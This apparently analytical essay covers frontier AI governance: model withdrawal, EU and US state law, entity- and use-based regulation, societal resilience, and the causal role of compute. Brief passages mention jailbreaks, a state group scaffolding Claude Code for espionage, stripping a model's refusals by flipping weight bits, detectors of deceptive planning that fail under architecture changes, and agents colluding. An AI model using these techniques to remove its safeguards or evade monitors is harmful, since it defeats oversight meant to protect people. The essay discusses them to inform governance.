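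The last resort is to withdraw a model, and the clearest example involves Anthropic. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The government was apparently worried about a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Two weeks later it let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reports. It lifted the remaining restrictions less than three weeks after the order, according to *OpenAI to release new frontier AI model* (Nair, 2026).

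The order used export-control law, but it was a model-focused intervention because it restricted access to particular models. It shows that a government can get a hosted model withdrawn very quickly. Transformer accepts that dangerous models may need government oversight, but calls this decision arbitrary because it was made without formal testing or an agreed threshold. Brad Carson, who leads a political group that supports AI safety, likewise said that governments should be able to recall dangerous models if the process is transparent and fair (Gold, 2026, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). This criticism is a good reason to settle the earlier steps in advance.

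### Which steps the law requires

The European Union comes closest to requiring the whole sequence. Its AI Act sets binding duties for models with systemic risk, and the Code of Practice for general-purpose models gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly let developers decide what the procedure contains.

| Step | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California and New York |
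|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Under the Code, the developer identifies systemic risks and works out how they could arise | The developer explains how it assesses catastrophic risk |
| Capability evaluation | The Act requires evaluation, including attempts to make the model misbehave | The developer chooses the tests and publishes a summary |
| Threshold | Under the Code, the developer defines levels of risk and decides which are acceptable | The developer sets its own |
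| Safeguards | The Act requires the developer to reduce systemic risks | The developer applies the safeguards in its published framework |
| Staged release | Optional | Optional |
| Monitoring | The Code requires monitoring after release, and the Act requires reports of serious incidents | The developer reports critical incidents |
| Withdrawal | The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | No comparable recall power |

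The American state laws give some legal force to developers' own frameworks. No statute required OpenAI to define Critical as it did, but once a large developer publishes its framework under SB 53, failing to follow it breaks the law. A developer can still limit what this rule requires of it by promising little in its framework.

Federal pre-release testing is formally voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. In practice, companies may find it hard to refuse. That same month, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request. Gold reports that OpenAI's chief executive told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI released the model widely in July, after further government testing.

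### Developers who won't cooperate

Nearly every step above depends on a developer who tests honestly, applies the safeguards and answers to a government that cares about them. Ansari examined twenty ways of governing models in use, such as monitoring requests and blocking answers. Fifteen rely on technology that large providers already operate commercially, but none was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Checks that a hosting company applies from outside the model may still work even if someone trains away the model's refusals.

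The usual reply is that few companies develop frontier models, and most of them are subject to some relevant law. The leading American developers do business in California, and the EU's rules apply to any company that offers a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The June order also shows that a government can force a reluctant company to act within hours.

This reply works well for companies that sell access to models on their own servers. It works much less well for a foreign developer that publishes its weights, which nobody can recall. It doesn't work at all for a state that trains a model in secret for its own use. How much these exceptions matter depends on how far those developers are behind the leading companies. Goemans and colleagues make the same point about open-weight models, arguing that acting on models largely requires the powerful closed models to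 stay ahead of the open ones. If an open-weight model with Astra's hacking ability appears a year after Astra, OpenAI's safeguards will have given defenders a year to repair their software.

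## The case for acting on organisations, systems and uses

Some researchers think the choice between compute and models leaves out better targets. A model does nothing until someone connects it to other software and gives it a task, and the company that trained it takes many risks that don't come from any single model. Governments could therefore regulate the systems built around models, the organisations that develop them or the ways people use them. They could also prepare society for harms that the other measures fail to prevent.

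### How capability grows after training

Much of model-focused governance rests on the assumption that training compute and data largely determine what a model can do. Caputo (2025) explains that this assumption let governments roughly predict a new model's capability from the size of its pre-training run. Goemans and colleagues argue that the assumption is weakening because capability also grows after training. They call these improvements non-model gains and describe three that already matter.

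Inference gain is the improvement that comes from letting a model compute for longer. A user can also have the model make many attempts and combine them, which sometimes lets a small open-weight model match a larger one. A malicious user may then not need to break a closed model's safeguards, because a weaker model without safeguards is good enough.

Systems gain is the added capability that comes from the software around a model, called a scaffold. A scaffold can include tools, elaborate instructions and ways for several copies of a model to divide the work. Google's Big Sleep, which connects a language model to a code browser and a debugger, was the first system of its kind to discover a previously unknown software flaw. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's Claude Code for a spying campaign. Scaffolds cost little compared with pre-training,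 and once someone publishes a design, anyone can copy it.

Asset gain comes from resources that the developer and its testers lack, such as classified data, undisclosed software flaws or specialised hardware. A government that connected a model to its secret collection of software flaws might have a far better hacking tool than the developer had tested. Few actors hold such assets, so this problem is narrower, but its size is very hard to estimate.

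These gains weaken controls that a developer applies before release. Suppose testers spend $100,000 trying to make a model break into a web browser, and fail. The developer releases the model with light safeguards, and six months later someone publishes a scaffold that lets the same model succeed for $1,000. Goemans and colleagues call the testers' mistake an elicitation failure. If the developer then finds that it can't block the attack, that is a mitigation failure. The expected harm from missing the capability is the overhang cost, which rises with the damage the attack could do. The paper concentrates on elicitation failure because a developer can hardly guard against an ability it hasn't noticed.

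Three other developments could make testing before release less informative. When a model controls a robot, a mistake or a jailbreak can cause a physical accident. A model that keeps learning after release could drift from its tested behaviour. When a few models are used everywhere, the same subtle flaw can affect thousands of organisations at once.

Testing can adapt to some of this. Developers increasingly ask what an attacker with a given budget could get out of a model in a given time, rather than looking for the absolute limit of its abilities. They can also retest released models when new techniques appear, and try to forecast future gains. Gains from more inference compute are fairly predictable, so they are easier to forecast than gains from new scaffolds.

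One objection is that the base model, meaning the model without these additions, still limits what any scaffold or amount of inference can achieve. Goemans and colleagues concede that many of the best-known examples, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. They reply that as widely available models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the highest level remains at the frontier. This reply is good for dangers that older models are already close to posing, but weaker for new dangers, which would still tend to appear first in the best models. Complex scaffolds may also help a strong base model more than a weak one, in which case systems gain makes advances in base models more important. The paper concludes that model-level governance should be "complemented rather than replaced".

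### Who would have to do what

Goemans and colleagues describe four additional kinds of governance, with societal resilience as a backstop. Each places the work on different people.

| Approach | Who would act | What they would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| System governance | Companies that build products on other companies' models | Test and safeguard products that are much more capable than the base model | There are many such companies, and few of their products matter |
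| Entity governance | Organisations that develop or deploy frontier models and systems | Set up reporting channels and safety committees, and possibly register or seek authorisation | It can turn into paperwork or favour established firms |
| Agent governance | Developers and operators of AI agents | Limit what agents can access, give them identifiers and set rules for how they communicate | Tests of single models don't show how groups of agents behave |
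| Cloud governance | Companies that rent out computing or host models | Check customers and look for signs of dangerous use | Privacy law, contracts and cost |
| Societal resilience | Governments, public services and likely targets | Make attacks harder to complete and easier to recover from | Little evidence shows which measures work |

A language-learning app doesn't need the safety procedures of a frontier developer, even if it uses a frontier model. System governance would apply to cases such as a coding assistant that is far better at finding software flaws than the model inside it. The assistant's maker is best placed to test the product because it knows the whole system, but it would need the model's developer to explain what earlier tests had covered.

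Two AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) could work against each other or collude even if each behaves well alone. Giving each agent an identifier would at least let investigators trace an action to the agent that took it.

The cloud proposal partly extends compute-focused intervention from training to inference. A provider could look for unusual surges in a customer's computing, automatically filter for dangerous content, and inspect selected records only when both methods produced warnings that the customer's known business didn't explain. But Ansari points out that identity checks for training deal with large, identifiable customers running long jobs, whereas inference involves huge numbers of small requests, many generated by programs. Goemans and colleagues also doubt that misuse will always use enough compute to stand out.

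Critics could fairly say that such plans are premature, and that regulators who attempt all of them will do each one badly. Goemans and colleagues accept that some obstacles may be insurmountable, but they don't want governments to wait until model-level governance has failed before preparing. Their argument supports research and trials more strongly than it supports immediate legal duties.

### Regulating the developer

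The most developed of these alternatives is entity-based regulation, which assigns duties to a company based on facts about the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose it in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Their sample law covers anyone who spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion in a calendar year on research and development of broadly capable AI.

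One of Ball and Ramakrishnan's reasons for focusing on companies is that definitions based on models go out of date. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. At about the same time, OpenAI released o1, which improved mainly through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Its smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the threshold. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether failed experiments count towards the threshold, and whether all the computation does for a model that never stops learning. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the list of leading companies, and how much they spend, to change more slowly than the technology.

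A law could instead apply to any model that shows a dangerous capability, but then a developer could avoid regulation by not looking for one. A spending test avoids this problem because it applies whether or not the developer looks for dangerous capabilities.

Their other main argument is that some risks don't come from the properties of any model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable training method from foreign spies, overlook an employee who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal oversight body. Two models that are fairly safe separately can also be dangerous together, such as when one is a capable agent and the other contains restricted facts about pathogens. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, because a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. A drug manufacturer's actions, by contrast, rarely make a medicine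 more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

Entity-based rules can also avoid disputes over what counts as a new model. A covered developer could report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it had found in models it was training, storing or using. It would also report any decision likely to cause a large gain in capability, whether it called the result a new model or an update.

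Companies might try to avoid regulation by dividing their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. Another objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to many smaller developers. They admit they have no very good solution to this, but suggest investing heavily in the resilience of critical infrastructure.

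California and New York have since combined a compute threshold with a revenue test. Unlike a test of research spending, a revenue test could miss a well-funded start-up that had spent $1 billion on training but had no product. A test based on revenue alone would also cover large companies that had only begun to experiment with AI.

Entity-based regulation mainly determines who the law covers, and less what they must do. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave the duties open, with options ranging from public disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear power plants face. Many of the duties would still concern testing and safeguarding models. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no American law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. It adds that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments in the past two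 years. If that is right, changing who the law covers will achieve little unless the law also sets a standard for their practices.

### Regulating by use

Safety engineers usually judge a machine in the conditions where it will work. For a self-driving car, those include the road layout, speed limits and weather. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this downstream safety and contrasts it with the upstream safety of frontier models, which researchers typically assess without a particular application in mind.

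Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that asking whether an AI model is safe usually makes no sense without specifying the context. Their best example is phishing. A fraudulent email may tell someone about a deadline and ask them to open an attachment. The danger lies in the attachment, which the model never sees, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only if it refused to write all emails. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most defences where attacks arrive, such as in email scanners. They make exceptions for material that is harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children.

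The argument works well for phishing but less well elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra's results in the biology test described earlier suggest that a model can sometimes tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Developers can also supply some of the missing context by vetting users. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replies that some interventions belong at the model level and others at the level of the system or its use, and that blanket rules against either are unhelpful.

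*Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (Frazier and Reddie, 2025) applies the idea to regulation. It compares a large truck driven slowly by an experienced driver with a small car driven at 90 miles per hour by a teenager. Frazier and Reddie would use training data to help judge whether a model suits a particular use. For example, a model that learned medicine mainly from North American hospitals may do badly with records from rural African clinics. Developers would disclose where their data came from, how old it was and which fields it covered. An industry body or government institute would rate models for different uses, much as a board rates video games. Frazier and Reddie still accept compute as a possible trigger for closer scrutiny.

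Such ratings could help a hospital choose a reliable model. They would do much less about a criminal, who has no reason to follow a rating, or about a model trained on data from almost every field.

Ball and Ramakrishnan add that users can't be expected to detect a model's tendency to deceive them, since it would probably arise in training. They also think use-based laws can be more burdensome than the alternatives. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs or services. Read literally, the bill might have required an employer to complete an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. A narrower bill could avoid that result, but lawmakers would still have to foresee which uses of a very general technology are dangerous.

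### Preparing society

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five stages: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and wider impact. Controls on capability intervene before development and diffusion. Adaptation takes as given which models exist and who has them, and intervenes before each of the later stages.

Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping to steal designs and sell them to a foreign state. The company can make the attempt harder by hiding its employees' contact details. It can make success less likely by training staff and requiring a second person to approve access to sensitive files. It can limit the damage from a successful theft by keeping false documents among the real ones. None of these defences depends on which model the criminal used, so they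 also work against open-weight models and models that a state has trained in secret.

The case for adaptation grows stronger as AI becomes cheaper to develop. Training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. If costs keep falling, governments that want to control a given level of capability will have to supervise ever smaller organisations, and perhaps eventually individuals.

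The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines resilience as society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. For biological attacks, companies that make DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, health services can detect outbreaks early, and governments can stockpile vaccines. For cyberattacks, organisations can isolate infected systems and restore them from offline copies. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes measuring preparedness, starting by defining the shock a society should withstand and the capacities that would help it do so.

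There is little evidence on how well most of these measures work against harms from AI. The measures also move costs from developers to everyone else, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. Public funding has been small. The UK AI Security Institute's grants for protecting societal systems came to at most £4 million, while private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but resilience is only one of the causes the pledge covers.

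AI can also strengthen defences. The AI tool Big Sleep reportedly stopped attackers from exploiting a software flaw in 2025, although similar tools can help attackers find flaws. Resilience seems less adequate in biology, where one study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that attackers already have the advantage and that AI may increase it.

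## What it means to say that compute comes first causally

Sastry and colleagues argue for governing compute mostly because it is easy to find, count and withhold. A more ambitious argument is that a government that wants to change how AI behaves should start with chips, because chips come before models in the causal chain and models come before behaviour.

Causal priority can mean at least five different things:

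| Claim | What would make it true | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Timing: compute comes earlier | Developers use the compute before the model can do anything | Whether compute affects what the model does |
| Necessity: a capability requires compute | Nobody could reach the capability with less than a certain amount | Whether other inputs are just as necessary |
| Size: compute makes a large difference | Changing compute, and nothing else, would change the outcome a lot | What the change would cost |
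| Route: compute acts only through the weights | Different training compute would make no difference if the weights and the conditions of use were the same | Whether to act on the compute or on the weights |
| Control: compute is easier to change | A government can change compute more cheaply and reliably than it can change other causes | Whether the outcome would respond |

The order in time is the easiest part of the claim to establish, at least for training compute, because training produces the model's weights. Inference compute is used after the weights exist. But an earlier event doesn't have to cause a later one. A barometer's needle drops before a storm, for example, but falling air pressure causes both.

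Training a model requires compute, but it also requires electricity and data. A more interesting claim is that some capability requires a certain amount of compute, such as 10²⁶ FLOP. That can only be true for a particular date and set of methods, because better algorithms lower the amount.

How easily something can be controlled depends as much on governments as on AI, and it doesn't show whether that thing is a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses the moon, whose gravity causes the tides although nobody can adjust it. Conversely, anyone can push a barometer's needle without changing the weather.

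Size and route are harder to pin down, because both depend on what it means for one thing to cause another.

### Causes and interventions

On the interventionist account of causation, X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y. The philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the best-known versions, which differ mainly in which ways of changing X qualify.

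Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, describes a system in which each variable has one equation that gives its value in terms of its direct causes and a random disturbance. To represent an intervention on X, Pearl deletes the equation for X, substitutes a fixed value x for X in the other equations, and leaves them otherwise unchanged. He wrote this as set(X = x), and his later work uses the do-operator, do(X = x).

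The do-operator distinguishes observing something from bringing it about. P(storm | needle low), the probability of a storm given that a barometer's needle is low, is high because low pressure causes both the low reading and the storm. P(storm | do(needle low)) is the ordinary chance of a storm, because pushing the needle down breaks its link with the pressure.

Comparisons between AI developers have the same problem. A company with ten times as much compute as its rivals probably also has more money for researchers and data, and its models may be better partly for those reasons. If so, cutting its compute would close less of the gap in model quality than we would expect from the raw comparison.

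Real policies rarely change only one thing. Woodward and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock set four conditions for an intervention, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists. An export licence rule could fail any of them:

- The intervention alone must determine the cause. Smuggled and home-made chips also affect how much compute a developer has.
- It must not affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the cause. News of the rule might lead the target country to fund research on better algorithms.
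- It must not result from something that affects the outcome by another route. A government may restrict a rival because the rival's researchers are making fast progress.
- It must leave other causes of the outcome unchanged. If a foreign laboratory happens to publish a more efficient training method in the same year, the rule's effect will be hard to isolate.

When a condition fails, outcomes after the rule takes effect don't measure the effect of compute alone. They may still measure the effect of the policy, including any research it prompted, and a government deciding whether to keep the rule may care more about that effect.

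### The causal graph

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects. In a simple graph for AI, arrows run from compute, algorithms and data to capability, and from capability and safeguards to behaviour. Institutions such as companies, investors and governments decide who gets compute, so another arrow runs from institutions to compute. The results then change the institutions. A company with a popular model can buy more chips, while a government alarmed by an accident may restrict them.

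Leaving an arrow out of a causal graph is also an assumption. This graph has no arrow from compute to safeguards, but compute thresholds create one by attaching safety duties to large training runs. The graph also has a single variable for compute, although inference compute can change what a model does without changing its weights. An export ban may affect both training and inference, since developers can often use the same chips for either.

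The arrows from institutions to compute, and eventually back to institutions, form a loop. Pearl's method requires a graph without loops, so each variable needs a date. Institutions at the start of 2026 affect compute in 2026, which affects capability and behaviour that year. That behaviour affects institutions at the start of 2027, which in turn affect compute that year.

Pearl's opening example is similar. Farmers decide whether to fumigate a field partly by how many worms it had last year, and fumigation changes how many it has this year. If they mostly treat the worst fields, a simple comparison of treated and untreated fields could make an effective chemical look useless. If a government restricts chips after seeing a rival's latest models, the effect of the restriction is hard to measure for the same reason.

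Once the variables have dates, it no longer makes sense to ask whether compute or institutions come first in general. Compute in 2026 comes after some institutional decisions and before others. Safeguards can also affect how much compute is used later. If better safeguards had prevented the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, OpenAI might not have paused training and might have used more compute that August. How strongly control of compute shapes institutions is a separate empirical question.

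### A linear example

A small model shows why a cause's position in the graph doesn't determine the size of its effect. Let C be training compute, A algorithms, S safeguards, K capability and B harmful behaviour. Leaving out data, suppose that:

K = aC + bA

B = cK − dS

The letters a, b, c and d stand for positive numbers. Substituting the first equation into the second gives:

B = acC + bcA − dS

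A one-unit cut in compute therefore lowers harmful behaviour by ac, while a one-unit increase in safeguards lowers it by d. Compute, unlike safeguards, is upstream of capability, but that doesn't make ac larger than d. If a = 0.5, c = 0.4 and d = 0.3, the cut in compute lowers B by 0.2 and the increase in safeguards lowers it by 0.3. If c is 0.8 instead, perhaps because attackers have become better at using capable models, the cut lowers B by 0.4 and is the stronger measure.

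These numbers depend on the choice of scale. If one unit of C is a tenfold change in FLOP, redefining it as a doubling would shrink a to about 30% of its former value, even though the real effect of compute is the same. A fair comparison would divide each effect by its cost. Suppose c is 0.8, a one-unit cut in compute costs $10 billion, and a one-unit increase in safeguards costs $3 billion. The cut then lowers B by 0.04 per billion dollars and the safeguards lower it by 0.1, so safeguards achieve more per dollar even though a unit of compute has the larger effect.

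Now suppose there is also an arrow from compute to safeguards, because a threshold law makes developers add half a unit of safeguards for every unit of compute. With the original numbers, a one-unit cut in compute lowers B by 0.2 through capability, but it also removes half a unit of safeguards, which raises B by 0.15. The net reduction is only 0.05. If the law required two-thirds of a unit, the two effects would cancel exactly. Compute would then have no total effect on harm, even though it would still increase harm through capability and reduce it through safeguards. An analyst who saw no correlation between compute and harm might wrongly conclude that compute was irrelevant.

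The equations also treat safeguards as subtracting a fixed amount of harm, though many safeguards would be better described as blocking a share of harmful uses. If they block a share s, the second equation becomes B = cK(1 − s), and a one-unit cut in compute lowers B by ac(1 − s). With the original numbers, that reduction is 0.2 when there are no safeguards and 0.02 when they block 90% of harmful uses. In this version, the effect of compute depends on how good the safeguards are, and compute controls prevent less harm as safeguards improve.

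### Existing models and future models

The causal graph can describe a single model or all the models that people might train, and compute plays a different part in each.

Once a model exists, its weights contain everything that its training compute contributed to its behaviour. Suppose two developers arrive at exactly the same weights, but one wasted half its compute on failed attempts. If the same people use both models with the same safeguards, software and inference compute, they should get the same range of answers. In causal graph terms, the weights and the conditions of use together block every path from training compute to behaviour. A regulator who knew both completely would learn nothing more about the model's behaviour from its FLOP total. In practice nobody can work out a model's behaviour from its weights, so the FLOP total can still be a useful clue.

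Compute is a real cause, even though it does harm through the weights. In *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, Yablo discusses an argument similar to the one that would deny this, drawn from Bertrand Russell. According to this argument, an earlier event can produce a later one only through something in between. Given that intermediary, it makes no difference whether the earlier event happened, so the earlier event isn't really a cause. Yablo points out that this reasoning would rule out every cause that comes before its effect, which is a good reason to reject it. It would also rule out the weights, since they do harm only through the model's answers and actions.

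In a more helpful example, Pearl assumes that smoking causes lung cancer only through the tar it leaves in the lungs. Someone who quits smoking stops adding tar but doesn't remove what is already there. Similarly, a limit on training compute doesn't affect existing weights but can change which weights people produce next.

Future models have no weights yet, so the amount of compute used to train them can still change. By changing it, a government could affect how many of these models there are, who trains them and how capable they are. The size of that effect is an empirical question, but the finished weights of older models don't make it zero.

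Training compute is fixed once a model is finished, but inference compute can still vary. Some compute-focused measures therefore apply to existing models, just as model-focused measures such as testing rules and release conditions apply to future ones.

Whether a training cap or a safeguard prevents more incidents can depend on the period measured and on whether the safeguard also works on new models. Suppose, for illustration, that existing models, all hosted by their developers, will cause four serious incidents a year, while new models will cause three in the first year, six in the second and nine in the third. A training cap that halves the incidents from new models prevents 1.5 in the first year and nine over the three years. A safeguard that halves the incidents from existing models prevents two in the first year and six over the three years. If developers can apply the same safeguard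 to each new model with equal success, it prevents 15 over the three years.

### From "upstream" to "intervene there"

Once a model has been trained, nobody can shrink its training run, so the argument that we should intervene on compute because it comes first causally fails for that model's training compute.

The inference is more plausible for future models. An intervention can affect only what comes after it, so an earlier one can reach more of the system. A limit on training affects how a model can be used by its developer, its customers and anyone who later steals it. Acting early is also valuable when there may be no later opportunity. The period before training may be one of the last in which governments can prevent a dangerous open-weight model, and in that case the fact that compute comes earlier is a reason to act on it.

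Being upstream isn't a sufficient reason to target compute, because chips have causes further upstream. They depend on lithography machines, which depend on engineers who studied physics at university, yet hardly anyone thinks AI policy should start by restricting physics degrees. Advocates of compute controls stop at chips and the machines that make them because a few companies supply them and governments can track and withhold them. This is an argument that governments can control compute. Advocates also need evidence that doing so would change the outcome, and calling compute "upstream" does little to support either claim.

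If compute acts only through the weights, that is a reason to act on the weights. Compute, algorithms and data all contribute to them, so a government with complete control over the weights could block harm from all three sources. In the linear example, a measure that held K at some value k would make B equal to ck − dS, whatever happened to C or A. A cap on compute would not stop A from rising, so the government would have to lower C by a further b/a units to keep K constant after algorithms improved by one unit.

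Complete control over weights is unrealistic. A developer can hide them on a hard drive, and neither the developer nor the government can set a future model's capability to a chosen value. Compute can be the better target even though it offers less complete control, if governments' control over it is strong enough.

### Specificity and proportionality

Two causes with equally large effects can differ in how useful they are to a policymaker. *Causation in Biology* (Woodward 2009) describes three characteristics of causal relationships that matter here. A relationship is stable if it still holds when background conditions change. It is proportional if changes in the cause line up with changes in the effect and neither is described with irrelevant detail. A cause is specific in one sense if its different states produce correspondingly different states of the effect, and in another sense if it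 comes close to having only one effect.

A radio's on-off switch and tuning dial both affect what comes out of the speaker, but the dial is more specific because it determines which station the listener hears when the radio is on. Compute has some features of both. Developers can use a little more or less of it, so it gives them fairly fine control over the scale of training, but it gives them poor control over which abilities improve, as GPT-6 Astra's uneven gains in hacking and biology showed. A filter for requests about pathogens is much more specific because it is meant to change one kind of answer.

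A specific measure, such as a filter, has an advantage when a government knows which ability it wants to restrict. But a filter can't cover a danger that its designers haven't thought of, so a less specific measure may be better when the government fears an ability that nobody has identified. A limit on training compute might reduce that danger, along with the model's other abilities.

Proportionality concerns how a cause is described. The standard example comes from Yablo's 1992 work, as the Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) explains. A pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck at red targets and only red ones. Someone shows her a scarlet target and she pecks. It is better to say that she pecked because the target was red than because it was scarlet, since she would have pecked at any other shade of red too.

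More exactly, Yablo says that x screens off y from an effect if the effect would still have occurred had x occurred without y. The target's redness screens off its scarletness, because a crimson target would have had the same effect. His principle applies when one candidate cause is part of another, as being red is part of being scarlet. We can't use it to decide whether compute or the weights caused some harm, because neither is part of the other in this sense.

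The philosophers disagree about whether the more specific statement is false or merely less informative. Yablo claims that the target's scarlet colour did not cause the peck. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, mostly uses a weaker test, which requires only that some intervention on X would change Y. Replacing the scarlet target with a green one would stop the pecking, so scarlet passes. He also considers a stricter test, under which every intervention that changes X from one value to another must produce the same change in Y. If the only options are "scarlet" and "not scarlet", scarlet fails this test, because a target that isn't scarlet might still be red.

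Compute easily passes the weaker test as a cause of dangerous capability. If a developer had trained a frontier model with a billionth of the compute, the result would not have been a frontier model. Algorithms and data also pass this test, so "compute is a cause" is true but of little use in choosing policy.

A compute threshold can be too specific to explain why a model is dangerous. Suppose a model gains a dangerous hacking ability from a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but a run of 9 × 10²⁵ would have produced the same ability. Saying that the model is dangerous because its training exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP would then be like saying that Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at anything red, pecked because the target was scarlet. A law that led the developer to train just below the threshold would not prevent the model from gaining the ability. A test of the hacking ability itself would track the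 danger more closely, if the test worked.

Model-focused claims can also be too specific. Suppose an attacker used one AI model, but five other available models would have helped just as well. That model's weights were a cause of the attack, but the availability of some model with the necessary ability made the difference. Withdrawing the one the attacker used wouldn't prevent the next attack. A government would have to act on all six models, limit how many people can train comparable ones, or protect the likely targets. Proportionality therefore favours a broader measure here, whereas it favoured detailed evidence about models in the earlier case.

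### Changes in the layers beneath a model

Some AI safety researchers make an argument about stability that could be mistaken for a case for compute governance because of the word "substrate". They use it to mean the environment in which a system is implemented, including its architecture, the format in which a computer stores its weights, and the physical hardware. When "substrate-focused" is used as a name for compute-focused intervention, it refers only to chips, data centres and access to them.

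The researchers worry that an intervention on a model's internal mechanisms may stop working when something beneath those mechanisms changes. Suppose a team finds a pattern of internal activity that appears when a model plans to deceive its user, and builds a detector for it. If the developer adopts a new architecture, the pattern may take another form. If the developer connects the model to external memory and other programs, part of the planning may happen outside the activity the detector monitors.

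Even the storage format can affect safety. Experimenters have removed a model's trained refusals by flipping fewer than 25 of the bits storing its weights. Such attacks vary between formats in how easily they succeed and which parts of the model they exploit. A developer who tests a model in one format and then compresses it to save money can't assume that all the results still apply.

These are good reasons to repeat safety tests after changing the architecture, the format or the software around a model, but they don't show that restricting chips would work better. An export licence doesn't determine how a developer stores its weights or whether an old detector fits a new architecture. The argument applies much less to safeguards that don't depend on a model's internal mechanisms, such as checking customers' identities.

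Compute measures also depend on lower layers, such as the number formats that chips use. Many AI chips perform more operations per second on less precise numbers, so the same machine can record a higher FLOP total in the same time without doing proportionately more useful work. If developers change number formats while a threshold stays at 10²⁶ operations, the threshold may cover a different set of models from the one officials intended.

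## How far compute determines what models can do

Outside researchers can't retrain a frontier model with a tenth of the compute to see what changes. They mostly compare released models, which differ in much more than compute.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, try to separate compute from the other differences. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, estimated each one's training compute, and recorded its score on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. They then fitted this equation:

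ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the model's score, corrected for guessing, and c is its training compute. The term δ depends on which of three periods the model came out in, so it captures progress that all developers share. The term ν depends on the developer and captures its private methods and data, the "secret sauce" of the title. The term ε covers everything else about the model.

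The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score. Mertens and colleagues estimate β at 0.79, so a model with a tenth of the compute has log-odds 0.79 lower, which multiplies its odds by about 0.45. A score of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, would fall to about 64%, or odds of 1.8 to 1.

| Original score | With a tenth of the compute, using all 809 models | With a tenth of the compute, using only larger models from major developers |
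|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 92% |
| 80% | 64% | 71% |
| 50% | 31% | 38% |

The last column uses the lower estimate of β, 0.47, which comes from 61 of the larger models made by major developers. The sample is small, but it suggests that the figure for all models overstates how much a tenfold cut in compute would reduce a leading developer's performance on this test.

### The frontier and the models behind it

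Across all 809 models, differences in compute explain about a third of the variation in scores. Almost half the variation is specific to the individual model.

Compute matters much more at the frontier. The best model of the first period, Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the best of the last, GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. GPT-4.5 used roughly 5,000 times as much compute, which by itself predicts a rise of 2.9. Shared progress adds 0.7 and the change of developer adds 0.3, while GPT-4.5's own inefficiency subtracts 1.3. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama 2 70B's predicted score to compute, and 88% of GPT-4.5's. These percentages can't be compared directly with the "third" above, because they are shares of each model's predicted score, while the third is a share of the differences among hundreds of models.

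Better methods matter more for smaller models. Because of shared progress, a model from the first period needed 7.5 times as much compute as one from the last to get the same score. Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's about 2.3 times. The compute that a major developer needed to reach a modest score of 15% fell about 50-fold, from 10²³·¹ to 10²¹·⁴ FLOP. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold.

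All of these figures describe associations, so they partly reflect the better researchers and data that usually come with more compute. The developer term removes such advantages only if they stay constant. If a company hires better people in the same year that it buys more chips, β includes the effect of the new hires and is too high. But β also leaves out the effect of having less compute for experiments, which use most of AI companies' compute. A company that lost nine-tenths of its chips would have to give up most of its experiments as well as shrink its final training run. The true effect of a cut could therefore be smaller or larger than the table suggests.

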